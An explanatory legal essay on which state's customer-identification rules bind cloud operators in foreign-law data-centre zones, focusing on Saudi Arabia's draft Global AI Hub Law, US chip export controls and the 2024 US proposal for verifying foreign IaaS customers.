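# Who must identify cloud customers in data-centre zones governed by a foreign state's law

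## Data-centre zones under foreign law and why their customers are screened

A data-centre zone under foreign law is a data centre, or a marked-off part of one, where a foreign state's law applies with the host state's agreement or permission. The first governments to set up such zones wanted a safe place abroad for copies of their own records. Bahrain has since extended the idea to commercial cloud companies, which rent computing power to customers from many countries, and Saudi Arabia has drafted a law to do the same. These companies have to identify their customers, and more than one government has reason to set the rules for how they do so in a zone.

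Suppose an American cloud company runs a data hall outside Riyadh, and Saudi Arabia has agreed with Germany that German law applies inside the hall. A Malaysian software firm applies for an account and asks to rent several hundred AI chips for three months. Saudi Arabia is the host state, on whose territory the zone stands. Germany is the guest state, whose law applies inside. The United States is the home state, under whose law the operator (the company that runs the hall and rents out its computing power) or its parent company exists. The Malaysian firm would be a tenant. Before it gets the chips, somebody should establish that the firm exists, who owns it, and whether any government forbids doing business with it. Saudi, German and American officials could each insist that the operator do this by their own rules, which may require different documents.

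This case is partly hypothetical, because the Saudi statute that would allow foreign law to apply inside a data centre is still a draft. The data centres themselves are close to opening. Amazon Web Services, the cloud arm of the American company Amazon, announced in Riyadh that its first group of Saudi data centres was on track to open in December 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026). Amazon Web Services also plans to offer up to 50 megawatts of capacity by 2028 with HUMAIN, a company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund.

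### What tenants rent, and why governments want to know who they are

Customers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) rent servers, storage and networks on which they run their own software. The provider of a web-mail service or chatbot wrote the software and has a fair idea of what it does, whereas an IaaS provider supplies a nearly empty machine. The customer can log in from anywhere, install what it likes, and often encrypts its data. The provider sees the traffic volume, the load on the chips and the bill, but it is hard to see what the customer is doing, which makes it important to know who the customer is.

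The know-your-customer (KYC) check, a procedure for identifying customers, comes from banking. The bank collects a customer's name, address and, for a company, its registration details, and verifies them against documents or public registers. It then identifies the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the customer, compares all these names with sanctions lists, and reviews the file periodically while the account stays open. Banks do this mainly to keep out laundered money. A cloud company has a weaker commercial motive, since it mainly needs to know that the customer's card payment will go through. Sanctions law gives it a reason to compare the account name with a list, but the comparison proves little if nobody has verified the name.

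Governments want more than that for two main reasons. One is cyberattacks. An attacker targeting a ministry's network rarely works from a machine that can easily be traced to them. Renting a server in the victim's own country is cheap and makes the traffic look domestic. Investigators can trace the attack to the cloud company, whose account records may be the only link between the rented server and a person. If the attacker signed up under a false name and paid with a prepaid card, those records won't identify them, and they have probably moved to another server anyway. Largely for this reason, the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud providers verify the identities of their foreign customers.

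The other reason for screening customers is to control access to restricted chips. Export controls traditionally apply to shipments, so a seller needs a licence before sending a chip across a border. A company that cannot buy the chips may still be able to rent time on chips in a third country, in which case only data crosses the border. A US chip rule in force since 19 November 2026 addresses this kind of remote use.

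These two purposes require different facts. After an attack, investigators need a real person they can find and records that have survived. For chip control, the operator must know before service starts where the tenant's ultimate parent company is headquartered. A check that serves one purpose can be nearly useless for the other. For example, a verified passport of the Malaysian firm's managing director would help the police but reveal nothing about a parent company in a country under a US arms embargo.

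Chips have been part of the Saudi plans from early on. Political analysts and industry insiders told Computer Weekly in the spring of 2025 that the draft law would help the kingdom obtain AI chips that US controls had kept from it. The US then dropped those controls, and Nvidia announced a deal to ship 18,000 of its advanced chips to the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, the first stage of a plan for several hundred thousand over five years. The dispute over US controls was about who may own the chips and where they may be located. Once the chips are in a Saudi data centre and available for rent, whoever screens the tenants decides who can use them.

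### Data embassies, from Estonia to Bahrain

Lawyers and officials usually call such zones "data embassies". Reed Smith, a law firm, defines a data embassy as a data centre in one country that is under the jurisdiction and control of another party, usually a foreign government. The comparison with an embassy is loose, because it is unclear whether the Vienna Convention of 1961, which protects diplomats and their premises, covers data centres. EnterpriseAM explains that this is why states write separate bilateral agreements for them.

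Large cyberattacks in 2007 knocked out banks, newspapers and government websites in Estonia. In 2017 the country set up the first digital embassy, signing an agreement with Luxembourg to keep government data and essential registries in a protected facility on Luxembourg's soil, under Estonian control. ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026) lists the contents as the land, population and business registers and the state gazette. Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026).

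Neither Estonia's nor Monaco's arrangement raises a screening problem. Estonia's facility has one user, the Estonian state, which stores only its own data and so has nobody to screen. *Data embassies* (Nighat, 2026) names Microsoft, Dell EMC, Ericsson and Telia among the private companies that helped with the project, but they are suppliers, which a government vets through procurement. Monaco's case is less well documented, but its facility very likely serves the Monegasque state alone, because the World Economic Forum and Nighat both treat it as a copy of Estonia's and mention no outside customers.

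Instead of negotiating a treaty with each guest, Bahrain passed a general statute in 2018. According to ComplexDiscovery, its title includes the words "Providing Cloud Computing Services to Foreign Parties". The statute allows foreign jurisdictions to apply their own laws to designated cloud environments in Bahrain, subject to case-by-case approval. The World Economic Forum gives the example of data that remains under Swiss law while held in Bahraini cloud centres. A "foreign party" that buys cloud services is a customer, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

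Nighat calls Bahrain and Saudi Arabia "sovereignty-sellers" because they hope to earn money and influence by hosting others' data and are not seeking protection for their own. The description seems right, and it explains the screening problem, since a seller wants many buyers. Demand may well be growing. Drone strikes hit Amazon data centres in West Asia in March 2026, which gave governments a new reason to want copies of their data elsewhere. India is exploring an arrangement with the United Arab Emirates, and Singapore is looking at a presence in GIFT City, a financial district in the Indian state of Gujarat, but both projects are still under discussion.

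### The three hubs in the Saudi draft

Saudi Arabia's telecommunications regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, published the draft Global AI Hub Law for comment on 14 April 2025. Despite its title, the draft deals with data centres and the law that applies in them. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) points out that "AI" appears only in the title. The draft sets out three types of "hub", each of which is either a whole data centre or a physically isolated and clearly demarcated section of one.

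| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The guest country | An approved private operator | An approved service provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
| Who may use it | The guest country only | The operator and its subscribers | The provider's customers |
| Whose law applies | The guest country's | The guest country's | For customer content, that of an approved foreign state where the customer has its domicile or incorporation |
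| What it requires | A treaty between the two states | A treaty, plus an agreement between the operator and the Saudi authority | Saudi approval of the hub and of the foreign state; no treaty needed |
| Outside customers to screen | None | Yes | Yes |

The private hub follows Estonia's model, and here too the only user is a government. According to O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*, the guest country's staff, premises, communications and data would have immunities to the extent set by the treaty, and Saudi officials could enter the premises only in an emergency such as a fire.

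The extended hub is the type that serves commercial customers. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes it as hosting by an operator "for itself or for its own subscribers' use", under the guest country's law. In return, the guest country would have to guarantee that the operator complies with the relevant laws and with international best practice on data protection and cybersecurity, according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*. The invented hall outside Riyadh is an extended hub, so Germany would answer to Saudi Arabia for the conduct of an American company.

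Commentators disagree about the extended hub. O'Connell writes that it hosts data for the guest country and that the operator only manages it. Its single customer would then again be a government, and only the virtual hub would raise the screening problem. But the regulator's own announcement says that both the extended and the virtual type are meant for major AI and cloud companies to host their worldwide customers in the kingdom (CST, 2025). Commentators also differ on how Saudi law applies to the operator. EnterpriseAM's *Sovereign AI data centers to land in the Kingdom* says that the operator manages the hub in compliance with Saudi law, while the guest country is responsible for applying its own law to the hosted data. Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) says that operators are subject to Saudi law outside the extended hub unless they have a specific exemption.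 This matters for screening because the operator checks new customers, and may do so in an office far from the data hall.

In the virtual hub, a Saudi-incorporated provider serves customers from several countries, and the applicable law varies with the customer. An American company could take part through a Saudi subsidiary, and the United States would still be the home state because of the parent company. The foreign law covers "customer content", meaning the software, data, text, audio, video and images that customers or their end users store or process through the hub. Courts and authorities of the designated state could issue binding orders about that content, and Saudi authorities would help enforce them. For the foreign state in the two commercial types, the draft uses "guest country" where there is a treaty and "designated foreign state" where there is only an approval. Both are guest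 states in the sense used here.

In a virtual hub, by contrast, the Malaysian firm's data could not come under German law, because a provider may designate only the law of the country where the customer is domiciled or incorporated. Malaysian law would apply, provided that Saudi Arabia had approved Malaysia. The provider must therefore find out where a customer is domiciled or incorporated before anyone can tell which foreign law covers its data. That takes at least a rudimentary KYC check, and the foreign law cannot prescribe how to do it, because the result determines which foreign law applies. A company incorporated in one country and domiciled in another could come under either country's law, and a shell company registered in Kuala Lumpur last month would pass the incorporation test without revealing anything about its owners.

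The draft does not seem to fill this gap. CMS, Clyde & Co, Pinsent Masons and Al Tamimi & Company all summarise it, Al Tamimi article by article, and none mentions a duty to verify customers or their owners. The closest provision is the supervisory role of a "competent authority", which the Saudi Council of Ministers has yet to designate. This body would keep a register of hubs, approve each virtual hub with its foreign states, and monitor compliance with international standards for security, privacy and lawful conduct. The monitoring power would probably allow it to require KYC checks by regulation, but it would still have to decide who must carry them out.

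The consultation on the draft closed on 14 May 2025, and the last stage recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Communications, Space, and Technology Commission closes consultation* is the processing of comments. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, an undated guide, states that the draft "has not been enacted to date". Nighat still called it a draft on 27 August 2026. The law would take effect sixty days after publication in the official gazette, so even a text published at the start of December 2026 would not bind anyone before the end of January 2027. The final version could also differ from the one the law firms analysed in spring 2025.

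### Why each of the three states might claim the check

Other governments would hold the host state responsible for attacks launched from its territory, so the Saudi draft reserves a right to act where hosting "could constitute, a harmful act against the Kingdom or any other state". Saudi officials can hardly judge whether hosting meets that test without knowing who the tenants are.

The guest state's law applies inside the zone, and in an extended hub the guest state also guarantees the operator's conduct, so it can regard customer checks as part of what it has promised to supervise. If the guest state is an EU member, its data-protection law may also apply there, a prospect that Nils Rauer of Pinsent Masons welcomes. That law governs how a company may collect and pass on people's identity papers.

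The home state can give orders directly to the operator or its parent, wherever the data centre is, and will not want its own companies renting restricted chips to buyers it has barred. How far each of these claims holds in law is a separate question. The American claim may not depend on the operator being American. Saudi Arabia is basing its plans on deals with Nvidia, Google and Oracle, and Nighat expects the result to run on American chips, cloud platforms and software, which would give the United States leverage over such a zone.

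## Deciding which state's screening rules bind the operator

Before the Malaysian firm gets its account, a lawyer for the American company outside Riyadh has to turn these competing claims into a list of duties. The draft Saudi law and the general rules on state jurisdiction suggest this order of work:

1. Establish which type of hub the hall is, since this determines whether it has outside customers and which legal documents exist.
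2. Read the treaty or the Saudi approval, together with the operator's own agreement with the Saudi authority. Does the foreign law cover only stored data, or also the operator's dealings with customers?
3. List the Saudi law that still applies, including the law for staff and offices outside the hall.
4. Add the duties that follow the company from its home state.
5. Add the duties that follow the chips.

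At each step the lawyer needs to know whether the state has authority over the operator and whether it has used that authority to require customer checks. Saudi Arabia has the strongest authority over a building near Riyadh, but it seems to have no rule requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities.

### The legal ground of each claim

The host state's claim rests on its right to regulate what anyone does on its territory, so Saudi Arabia needs nobody's permission to require customer checks in a data centre there. Under the hub law, it would agree not to use part of that power and keep the rest. Similarly, an ordinary embassy is on the host's territory and subject to the host's law, but the host's police may not enter without permission.

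Germany, the guest state, has no independent claim to the Riyadh hall, because the building, the operator and the tenant are all foreign to it. German law applies there only as far as Saudi Arabia consents. The World Economic Forum distinguishes consent by treaty, as between Estonia and Luxembourg, from consent under the host's own statute, as in Bahrain, which a government can put in place faster. A statute is also easier to undo, because the host's legislature can amend it alone. In Bahrain, a lawyer would have to read the individual approval as well as the statute.

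The home state relies on nationality to regulate the operator. States may regulate their own nationals abroad, and a company usually has the nationality of the state where it incorporated. If the American company runs the data hall through a branch, American rules apply to the branch directly. A Saudi subsidiary is legally a Saudi company, so the United States would have to regulate it through its American parent, and how far it can do so depends on the wording of each American rule.

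The United States can also claim authority over an operator, American or not, because of the equipment it uses. American export law applies to American-origin goods wherever they are, and to some foreign-made goods produced with American technology, which is how it reaches chips designed in California and made in Taiwan. Other governments have disputed this basis for jurisdiction. In 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, the European Community objected that goods and technology have no nationality. The objection is stronger if the current holder of the goods never dealt with an American authority, and weaker if the buyer consented to conditions in an export licence.

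*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models while they are in use, cites Hawkins and colleagues, who divide computing sovereignty into the territory of the data centre, the nationality of the provider and the nationality of the chip vendor. These match the claims of the host, the home state and the exporting state. The guest state has no place in the scheme because its claim depends entirely on an agreement. The paper also describes controls that the large cloud companies already sell for keeping processing within a chosen region. These controls determine where the processing happens, but a tenant in Riyadh would still be using an American company's service and American chips.

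### Making a rule and enforcing it on the spot

International law separates the power to make a rule from the power to enforce it. The Permanent Court of International Justice set out the distinction in 1927, after Turkey prosecuted a French ship's officer over a collision on the high seas. The court held that a state has wide freedom to make rules about people and events abroad, but may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. Many lawyers now think the freedom to make rules is too wide and look for a real link between the state and what it regulates, such as territory or nationality, but the limit on enforcement still stands.

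The United States can order the American company to collect ownership papers from every tenant in Riyadh, but it cannot send an official into the data hall to inspect them unless Saudi Arabia agrees. It can enforce the order by fining the company at home or refusing a licence for the next shipment of chips. German law would apply inside the hall, but Germany might have little means of enforcing it, since the operator's head office, bank accounts and senior staff may all be outside Germany. Unless the treaty gives German officials powers in Riyadh, they would depend on Saudi help. Saudi Arabia has courts and police nearby, but may have promised to keep them out of the zone.

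Weak enforcement makes it less risky for the operator to ignore a duty, but the duty still applies. A company that ignores an American rule in Riyadh may need an American export licence the following year.

### The Saudi draft, article by article

Articles 3 and 4 of the draft Global AI Hub Law deal with private hubs, which have no outside customers. According to Al Tamimi & Company, Articles 5 and 6, on extended hubs, make the operator fully responsible for managing the hub and require it to follow applicable laws, international standards and best practice in data protection and cybersecurity. The phrase "applicable laws" could include a duty to screen tenants, but only if the guest state's own law contained one. Applying German law in the hall, for example, would change nothing for the Malaysian firm unless German law required cloud companies to check their customers.

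Even then, the foreign law might not extend to signing up customers. Clyde & Co says the guest country's law governs the operator's services, which seem to include opening accounts. *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* (Singh, 2025) describes a narrower arrangement, in which the guest country's law governs the data while the operator manages the infrastructure under a regulatory agreement. EnterpriseAM reads it similarly. Where staff approve the account may also matter. If the sales team approves the Malaysian firm from an office in central Riyadh, Saudi law governs the approval unless the operator has an exemption. If the team sits in Dublin, neither Saudi nor German law clearly applies, and Irish law may apply as well.

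The agreements required for an extended hub could settle which state's screening rules bind the operator. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* explains that a hub needs two, one between the guest country and the Saudi competent authority and another between the operator and that authority. A treaty binds the states that sign it, so the operator's own agreement is the natural place to say whose customer check applies. Negotiators could easily forget to include such a clause. The World Economic Forum lists the matters on which any such arrangement needs clarity: immunities, dispute resolution, access rights, data disclosures, privacy laws and commercial use. It does not list customer identification, although the same paper warns that incomplete laws can leave loopholes in hosting arrangements.

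Articles 7 and 8 cover virtual hubs. Under the draft, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, customer content would be "subject to the exclusive jurisdiction, responsibility and liability" of the designated state's courts and public authorities. According to Al Tamimi & Company, those authorities would have oversight, investigation and enforcement powers over the content. A Malaysian court could therefore order the provider to hand over files that the Malaysian firm had stored in the hub. Saudi Arabia would help with foreign orders only within the limits of Saudi law, according to EnterpriseAM.

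It is unclear whether the same court could demand the provider's file on the firm itself, including its registration papers and list of owners. The provider compiles that file for its own purposes, so the draft's definition of customer content does not obviously cover it. An earlier Saudi regulation, the *Cloud Computing Regulatory Framework* from the telecommunications regulator CITC (now CST), named "Customer Content" and "Customer Data" separately, which suggests that Saudi drafters distinguish the two. On this reading, the designated state supervises what a tenant keeps in the hub, while Saudi law governs how the provider identifies the tenant.

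According to Clyde & Co's comparison of the hubs, the provider itself complies with the designated state's laws. Singh, by contrast, places virtual hubs under Saudi regulation and applies foreign law only to the handling of data. The text that Pinsent Masons quotes fits Singh's reading better, because it places the content under foreign jurisdiction and does not mention the provider's other business.

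Saudi Arabia reserves the power to act against harmful hosting, but this power does not require the provider to find out anything about its customers beforehand.

Article 9 allows the Council of Ministers or its delegate to end an arrangement if diplomatic relations cease or to protect national security. According to Pinsent Masons, the period for moving data and services elsewhere is 120 days, or longer if the notice specifies it. For private and extended hubs, the treaty sets how long the hub's privileges continue, according to Al Tamimi & Company. Investigators may need a tenant's identity long after these periods end, so the agreement or approval should specify who keeps the account files after the hub closes.

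Article 10 deals with the competent authority, and CMS names two candidates for the role, CST and the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority, which oversees the kingdom's personal data law. CST already registers cloud companies and could add customer checks to a system it runs. The data authority would focus on privacy and might worry more about how many identity documents a provider collects.

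The draft contains no duty to identify customers. It is only ten pages long, so the law firms that analysed it are unlikely to have missed one. Singh writes that virtual-hub operators must keep detailed records and be ready for audits, but this requirement does not appear in the law firms' summaries. Even if Singh is right, an operator could keep complete records of its own compliance without asking who owns a tenant.

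### Existing Saudi cloud rules

Saudi Arabia already regulates cloud companies, and some of its rules might apply inside a hub. Its regulator published the first cloud framework in 2018 (Baker McKenzie, 2018), and the fourth version has been in force since 10 October 2023 (CST, *Approval on the Update of the Cloud Computing Service Provisioning Regulations*, 2023).

Registration is the first requirement. Regulation 3.2.1, quoted in Song and Yates's *Korean IT Expansion in Saudi Arabia*, applies to cloud providers with "direct or effective control" over a data centre or other critical cloud infrastructure hosted and used in the kingdom. The paper also lists general duties, which cover contract contents, unfair terms, protection of customer data, quality standards and liability for unlawful content. Most of these protect the customer from the provider, and none requires the provider to verify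 a customer's identity.

A separate set of regulations covers data-centre landlords, who supply space, power and cooling for other companies' servers. If the American company rents its hall from a Saudi landlord, it is the landlord's customer. The landlord's duties include registering each site, admitting only authorised people and telling customers about its insurance, but Song and Yates list no duty to look past the American company to the Malaysian firm. Breaches can cost up to 25 million riyals, about $6.6 million, and the regulator can suspend or revoke the registration.

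One Saudi rule does make some providers sort their customers. CST's *Registration Guide in the Qualifying Category for Provision of Cloud Computing Services* (2023) describes a one-year registration for companies that do not yet meet the normal conditions. A newly built hub might well need it. These companies may serve individuals and the private sector, but not the government or financial sectors, so the American company would have to find out whether the Malaysian firm was a bank or a state body. The guide does not explain how to do this or whether the restriction covers foreign banks and governments. To register, a company must name the data centre, describe its services, submit a plan for meeting the normal conditions and comply with the controls of the National Cybersecurity Authority. The guide itself does not require customer identification, but the lawyer would have to check whether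 those controls do.

Most provisions of the older CITC framework applied only to services for customers with a residence or address in Saudi Arabia. For content and data in a Saudi data centre, however, a few provisions applied wherever the customer lived. These covered reports of major security breaches, removal of unlawful content and notification of cybercrime violations, and contracts generally could not override them. The Malaysian firm would have been subject only to these few provisions, none of which required identity checks.

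Accounts differ on which services the current version covers. Song and Yates write that it applies to services provided to subscribers in Saudi Arabia, which would exclude a firm in Kuala Lumpur. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Cloud Computing Services Provisioning Regulations including data localisation requirement* describes services "provided in the Kingdom", which could include any tenant of a Saudi data hall. The old split may well remain, since the registration rule has kept its number and much of its wording from the CITC text.

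If the hub law passes, it would probably prevail over the cloud regulations where the two conflict inside a hub, because it would be newer and more specific. Registration need not create a conflict, because an operator can register its data centre in Riyadh and still follow German law on customer records. Registration may also be negotiable, since the CST guide lets the regulator exempt anyone it thinks appropriate from the qualifying conditions, and gives very large data-centre projects as an example.

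Saudi law could make a check required by another state harder to complete. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Cloud Computing Regulatory Framework (CCRF) in Saudi Arabia* (2021), the third version of the rules barred a provider from passing subscriber data to any third party unless Saudi law required it. If the current version keeps that restriction and applies it to foreign tenants, the American company may collect the Malaysian firm's ownership papers to meet US requirements, but it would need a basis in Saudi law to send them to Washington, which the hub law or the operator's agreement would have to provide.

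### The circular rule in virtual hubs

In a virtual hub, the provider can designate only the law of the state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated. If Saudi law governs identification, as the narrower reading of Articles 7 and 8 implies, the provider can identify the customer first and then designate the law. If the designated state's law also governs identification, the provider cannot know which identification rules to follow until it has identified the customer.

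The provider could choose the screening rule by the nationality an applicant claims, but a company with ties to two states could then pick the lighter check. Suppose Malaysia required only an extract from the company register, while Switzerland required the extract and proof of the owners' identities. (Both rules are invented.) A company registered in Kuala Lumpur with its head office in Zurich applies and calls itself Malaysian. The provider follows the Malaysian rule, obtains the extract and confirms that the company is Malaysian. Had the company called itself Swiss, the provider would have followed the Swiss rule and confirmed its Swiss domicile. Since the provider would confirm either claim, a company that wants to hide its owners will call itself Malaysian. A forger would do the same, because a false extract is more likely to pass when the provider checks nothing else.

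Domicile adds to the difficulty because its meaning varies between legal systems. Under the EU's rules on which courts may hear a case, a company is domiciled where it has its registered seat, central administration or principal place of business, which can be in three different countries. An individual customer has no place of incorporation, so only domicile applies, and a person's domicile can depend on where they intend to stay.

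Courts have long faced a similar problem when they must apply the law of a person's domicile. An English court uses the English definition of domicile to decide where the person is domiciled. The Saudi authority could likewise define domicile for virtual hubs and list the documents that prove it. Every provider would then use the same entry check whatever the customer claimed, and the authority could enforce it because the providers are Saudi companies that need its approval. The check would put only the account file under Saudi rules. The designated state would keep its authority over the content, which limits the objection that foreign customers might raise if they chose the hub to avoid Saudi control.

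Alternatively, a provider could meet the strictest identification standard of any state that Saudi Arabia has approved for its hub, so that it would not have to know the customer's state in advance. But the burden would grow with each new approval, and some privacy laws forbid companies from collecting more personal data than they need, so a Saudi entry rule seems better.

Even a perfect entry check would leave tenants some choice of law. A corporate group based outside Malaysia can set up a subsidiary there, rent through it and have Malaysian law apply to its content. Companies often choose where to incorporate for tax or liability reasons, so this choice is not suspicious in itself. Saudi Arabia limits the options by deciding which states to approve. Singh describes the customers of a virtual hub as clients from designated states, which suggests that companies from other states could not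 use the hub. The provider formally designates the law, but it has little reason to refuse a tenant's preference if it wants the business.

Choosing Malaysia changes which courts can demand the tenant's data. It does not affect Saudi Arabia's power to act against harmful hosting, and it should not help a tenant get restricted chips, because chip controls depend on where the tenant's ultimate parent is headquartered.

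### Adding the duties that follow the company and the chips

American sanctions law forbids American companies to deal with listed persons wherever they operate. It doesn't prescribe a screening procedure, but an American company in Riyadh can hardly obey it without checking its tenants' names. The 2024 proposal would add a written customer identification program, but it binds nobody until the Commerce Department makes it final. The 2026 chip rule is already in force, so an operator whose hall contains chips covered by the rule has to find out who stands behind the tenant.

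The operator can comply with most of these duties at once. If one state requires a register extract and another the owners' names, it can collect both. The duties conflict only when one state forbids what another requires, as Saudi law might by barring the transfer of customer files.

The table assumes an American-owned operator, American chips and a Saudi law that follows the published draft. "Clear" means that a rule requires some check or makes one unavoidable. "Arguable" means that the duty to check depends on a disputed reading or on law outside the draft. "Absent" means that no known rule imposes that duty.

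| Claimant state | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state, by territory | Absent: no tenants | Absent, unless the operator's agreement adds a duty | Clear for domicile or incorporation; absent for owners |
| Guest state, by agreement | Absent: no tenants | Arguable: its own law must require checks and must cover the operator's services | Arguable, but weaker: the draft gives it authority over customer content |
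| Home state, by nationality | Absent: the guest country runs the hub | Clear for sanctions; absent for full identification while the 2024 proposal is not final | Arguable: the provider is a Saudi company with an American parent |
| Exporting state, by control of the chips | Absent: no tenants, though the exporter may vet the guest government | Clear for chips under the 2026 chip rule | Clear for chips under the 2026 chip rule |

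## Identifying customers under the 2024 US proposal, step by step

On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require a full customer check, going well beyond a comparison with sanctions lists. The Department has not finalised the rule, but the proposal is still worth following closely because it sets out the whole procedure, from a customer's application to the provider's yearly report to the government. A Saudi or German negotiator could copy much of it into a hub agreement. The full text is in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Department that also runs export controls.

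### Two executive orders behind one proposal

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021. According to the law firm Steptoe, the order built on a national emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 and made the Commerce Department responsible for writing identification and record-keeping rules for American IaaS providers with foreign customers. The department was also to impose "special measures", meaning restrictions on foreign countries or persons that used American cloud services for cyberattacks. The order's legal authority comes mainly from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which also supports most American sanctions.

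The order responded to attackers who rent servers and soon abandon them. These attackers are harder to trace when they rent through foreign resellers, some of whom never learn who their customers are. The order therefore required the Department to cover sub-lessees as well as lessees, specify the documents and procedures for verification, restrict who may see the records, and avoid an undue burden on providers.

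On 24 September 2021 the Department asked the public how it should do all this, and received 21 replies. It published no rule text for more than two years. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, on artificial intelligence, added two more requirements. Providers would have to report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models and make sure that their foreign resellers also verified customers. The January 2024 proposal carried out both orders, and the Department took comments on it until 29 April 2024.

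### Deciding whether the customer is foreign

The duties would fall on US persons that offer IaaS, but not on their foreign subsidiaries. The services covered include free trials, shared virtual servers, whole machines rented to one customer, and supporting services such as content delivery networks and proxies. The proposal excludes domain-name registration because a registrar provides no computing resources.

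Each provider would write its own customer identification program (CIP), suited to its size, products and risks, and would first have to determine which customers are foreign. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, companies formed under American law and anyone located in the United States, and everyone else is foreign. An account would be exempt only if the customer and all of its beneficial owners are US persons, so a Delaware company with one Malaysian beneficial owner would be covered. An exempt account could also become covered later if it gains a foreign beneficial owner or the customer resells part of it to a foreign person.

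The provider has to ask everyone some questions to find out who is foreign. The rule in the Saudi virtual hub is circular in a similar way, because the provider has to identify a customer before it knows which law applies. Under the Department's explanation of the proposal, the provider collects the minimum data from every applicant and verifies only the foreign ones, which is also how a single Saudi entry rule would solve the problem. But the regulation itself prescribes the minimum data only for foreign customers and owners, and lets each provider choose what to ask people who say they are American.

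Posing as an American is therefore the obvious way to evade the rule. The proposal requires "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be a US person, but it is unclear how much checking that involves. According to the Department's explanation, providers need not verify the identity of American customers. Under the proposed regulation itself, the other duties no longer apply once the provider has verified that the customer and all its beneficial owners are American. A provider that relied on the explanation could do much less checking than one that followed the regulation.

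### Finding the beneficial owners

A beneficial owner is an individual who either exercises "substantial control" over the customer or owns or controls at least 25 per cent of it. The Department left "substantial control" undefined and asked for comments on what it should mean.

Suppose the founder of the Malaysian firm owns 40 per cent, her brother 25 per cent, and three investors the remaining 35 per cent, with none holding more than 15 per cent. The founder and her brother are beneficial owners. If the brother sells one percentage point, he is no longer a beneficial owner unless he has substantial control. The provider does not have to identify the investors as beneficial owners unless one of them has substantial control, for example through a right to appoint the board.

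Beneficial owners are harder to identify when ownership runs through a chain of companies. Suppose a holding company owns 40 per cent of the firm, and a woman in Singapore owns 60 per cent of the holding company. Multiplying the shares gives her 24 per cent of the firm, just under the threshold. But she controls the holding company, so she arguably controls its entire 40 per cent stake. The definition includes the word "controls", which favours the second reading, but the proposal gives no method for the calculation.

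Because beneficial owners are individuals, a provider could also complete the file without recording the firm's parent company. If the parent is a listed company in Shanghai with thousands of small shareholders, there may be no individual with a 25 per cent stake. The provider might then name only the managers who exercise control, all of whom could be Malaysian. This gap is tolerable in a rule against cyberattacks but would be serious in a rule to control chips.

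### Collecting the data

Before opening an account, the provider would have to obtain at least the following from a foreign customer, and the same identifying information on its beneficial owners.

| | Individual | Company or other entity |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Full legal name | Business name, with every other name it uses or has used in business |
| Address | Home or business street address, or a US military post-office box if there is none | Principal place of business, or an address for inquiries if it is not a business |
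| Legal origin | Not applicable | Jurisdiction under whose law it exists |
| Owners | Not applicable | Names of the beneficial owners |
| Place of use | Where the customer will use the service | Where the customer will use the service |
| Payment | Means and source, such as a card, account or cryptocurrency wallet number | Means and source, such as a card, account or cryptocurrency wallet number |
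| Contact | Email address and telephone number | Email address and telephone number |
| Access | Internet (IP) addresses used to reach or administer the account, with dates and times | Internet (IP) addresses used to reach or administer the account, with dates and times |

The last row is a continuing log, so it cannot be complete before the account opens. The provider can use it to check that the person logging in still matches the file. If the Malaysian firm gives Kuala Lumpur as its place of use but every login comes from somewhere else, the provider has a reason to ask questions.

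The Department left out national identity numbers because commenters persuaded it that checking them would be unnecessary and too burdensome. But American banks must obtain an identification number from each customer, such as a taxpayer or passport number. Without such a number, it is harder for a provider to tell apart two people with the same name when it later checks a customer against a sanctions list.

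The Department believed that many providers already collected this information. However, commenters in 2021 reported that providers did not all collect the same data and normally required only an email address and a means of payment. Most of the ownership and address data would be new to such providers. The same data would also give a virtual-hub provider in Saudi Arabia most of what it needs to determine where a customer is incorporated or domiciled.

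### Verifying the customer

The provider must then verify the identities of the foreign customer and its beneficial owners before opening the account. It must have a "reasonable belief" that it knows who they really are. Its procedures must be risk-based, so it can check some accounts more closely than others, depending on the service, how the customer signed up, the information available and the provider's customer base. For example, an application from an unknown firm for several hundred AI chips should be checked more closely than one for a small web server.

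A provider may verify through documents, other means, or both. If it uses documents, its program must list the ones it accepts and how staff check that they are valid. For the Malaysian firm, it might take an extract from the company register and the passports of the founder and her brother, and confirm the extract directly with the register. Other means could include a commercial database or a call to a number the provider found independently. These examples are illustrative, as the proposal names no acceptable documents or databases. Executive Order 13984 directed the Department to set out the types of documentation required, but the Department left most of that decision to providers.

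Two honest providers could therefore run quite different checks and both comply. This flexibility suits the variety of cloud businesses, but it would be inconvenient in a zone, where a German or Saudi authority might want to know exactly what an American check had established. The Department asked whether it should refer to the digital identity guidelines of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. Those guidelines grade checks by strength, so another government could at least see which grade of check a customer had passed.

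For some company accounts, the provider must also gather information on other individuals, including those who sign for the company, if the ordinary methods fail or leave the provider unsure who the customer is.

### When verification fails

The program must specify in advance what happens if the provider cannot form a reasonable belief about the identity of a customer or beneficial owner. It must cover when to refuse an account, on what terms the customer may use one while checks continue (for example, with restricted permissions or closer monitoring), when to close it, and how to help legitimate customers who failed the check or had their identity stolen.

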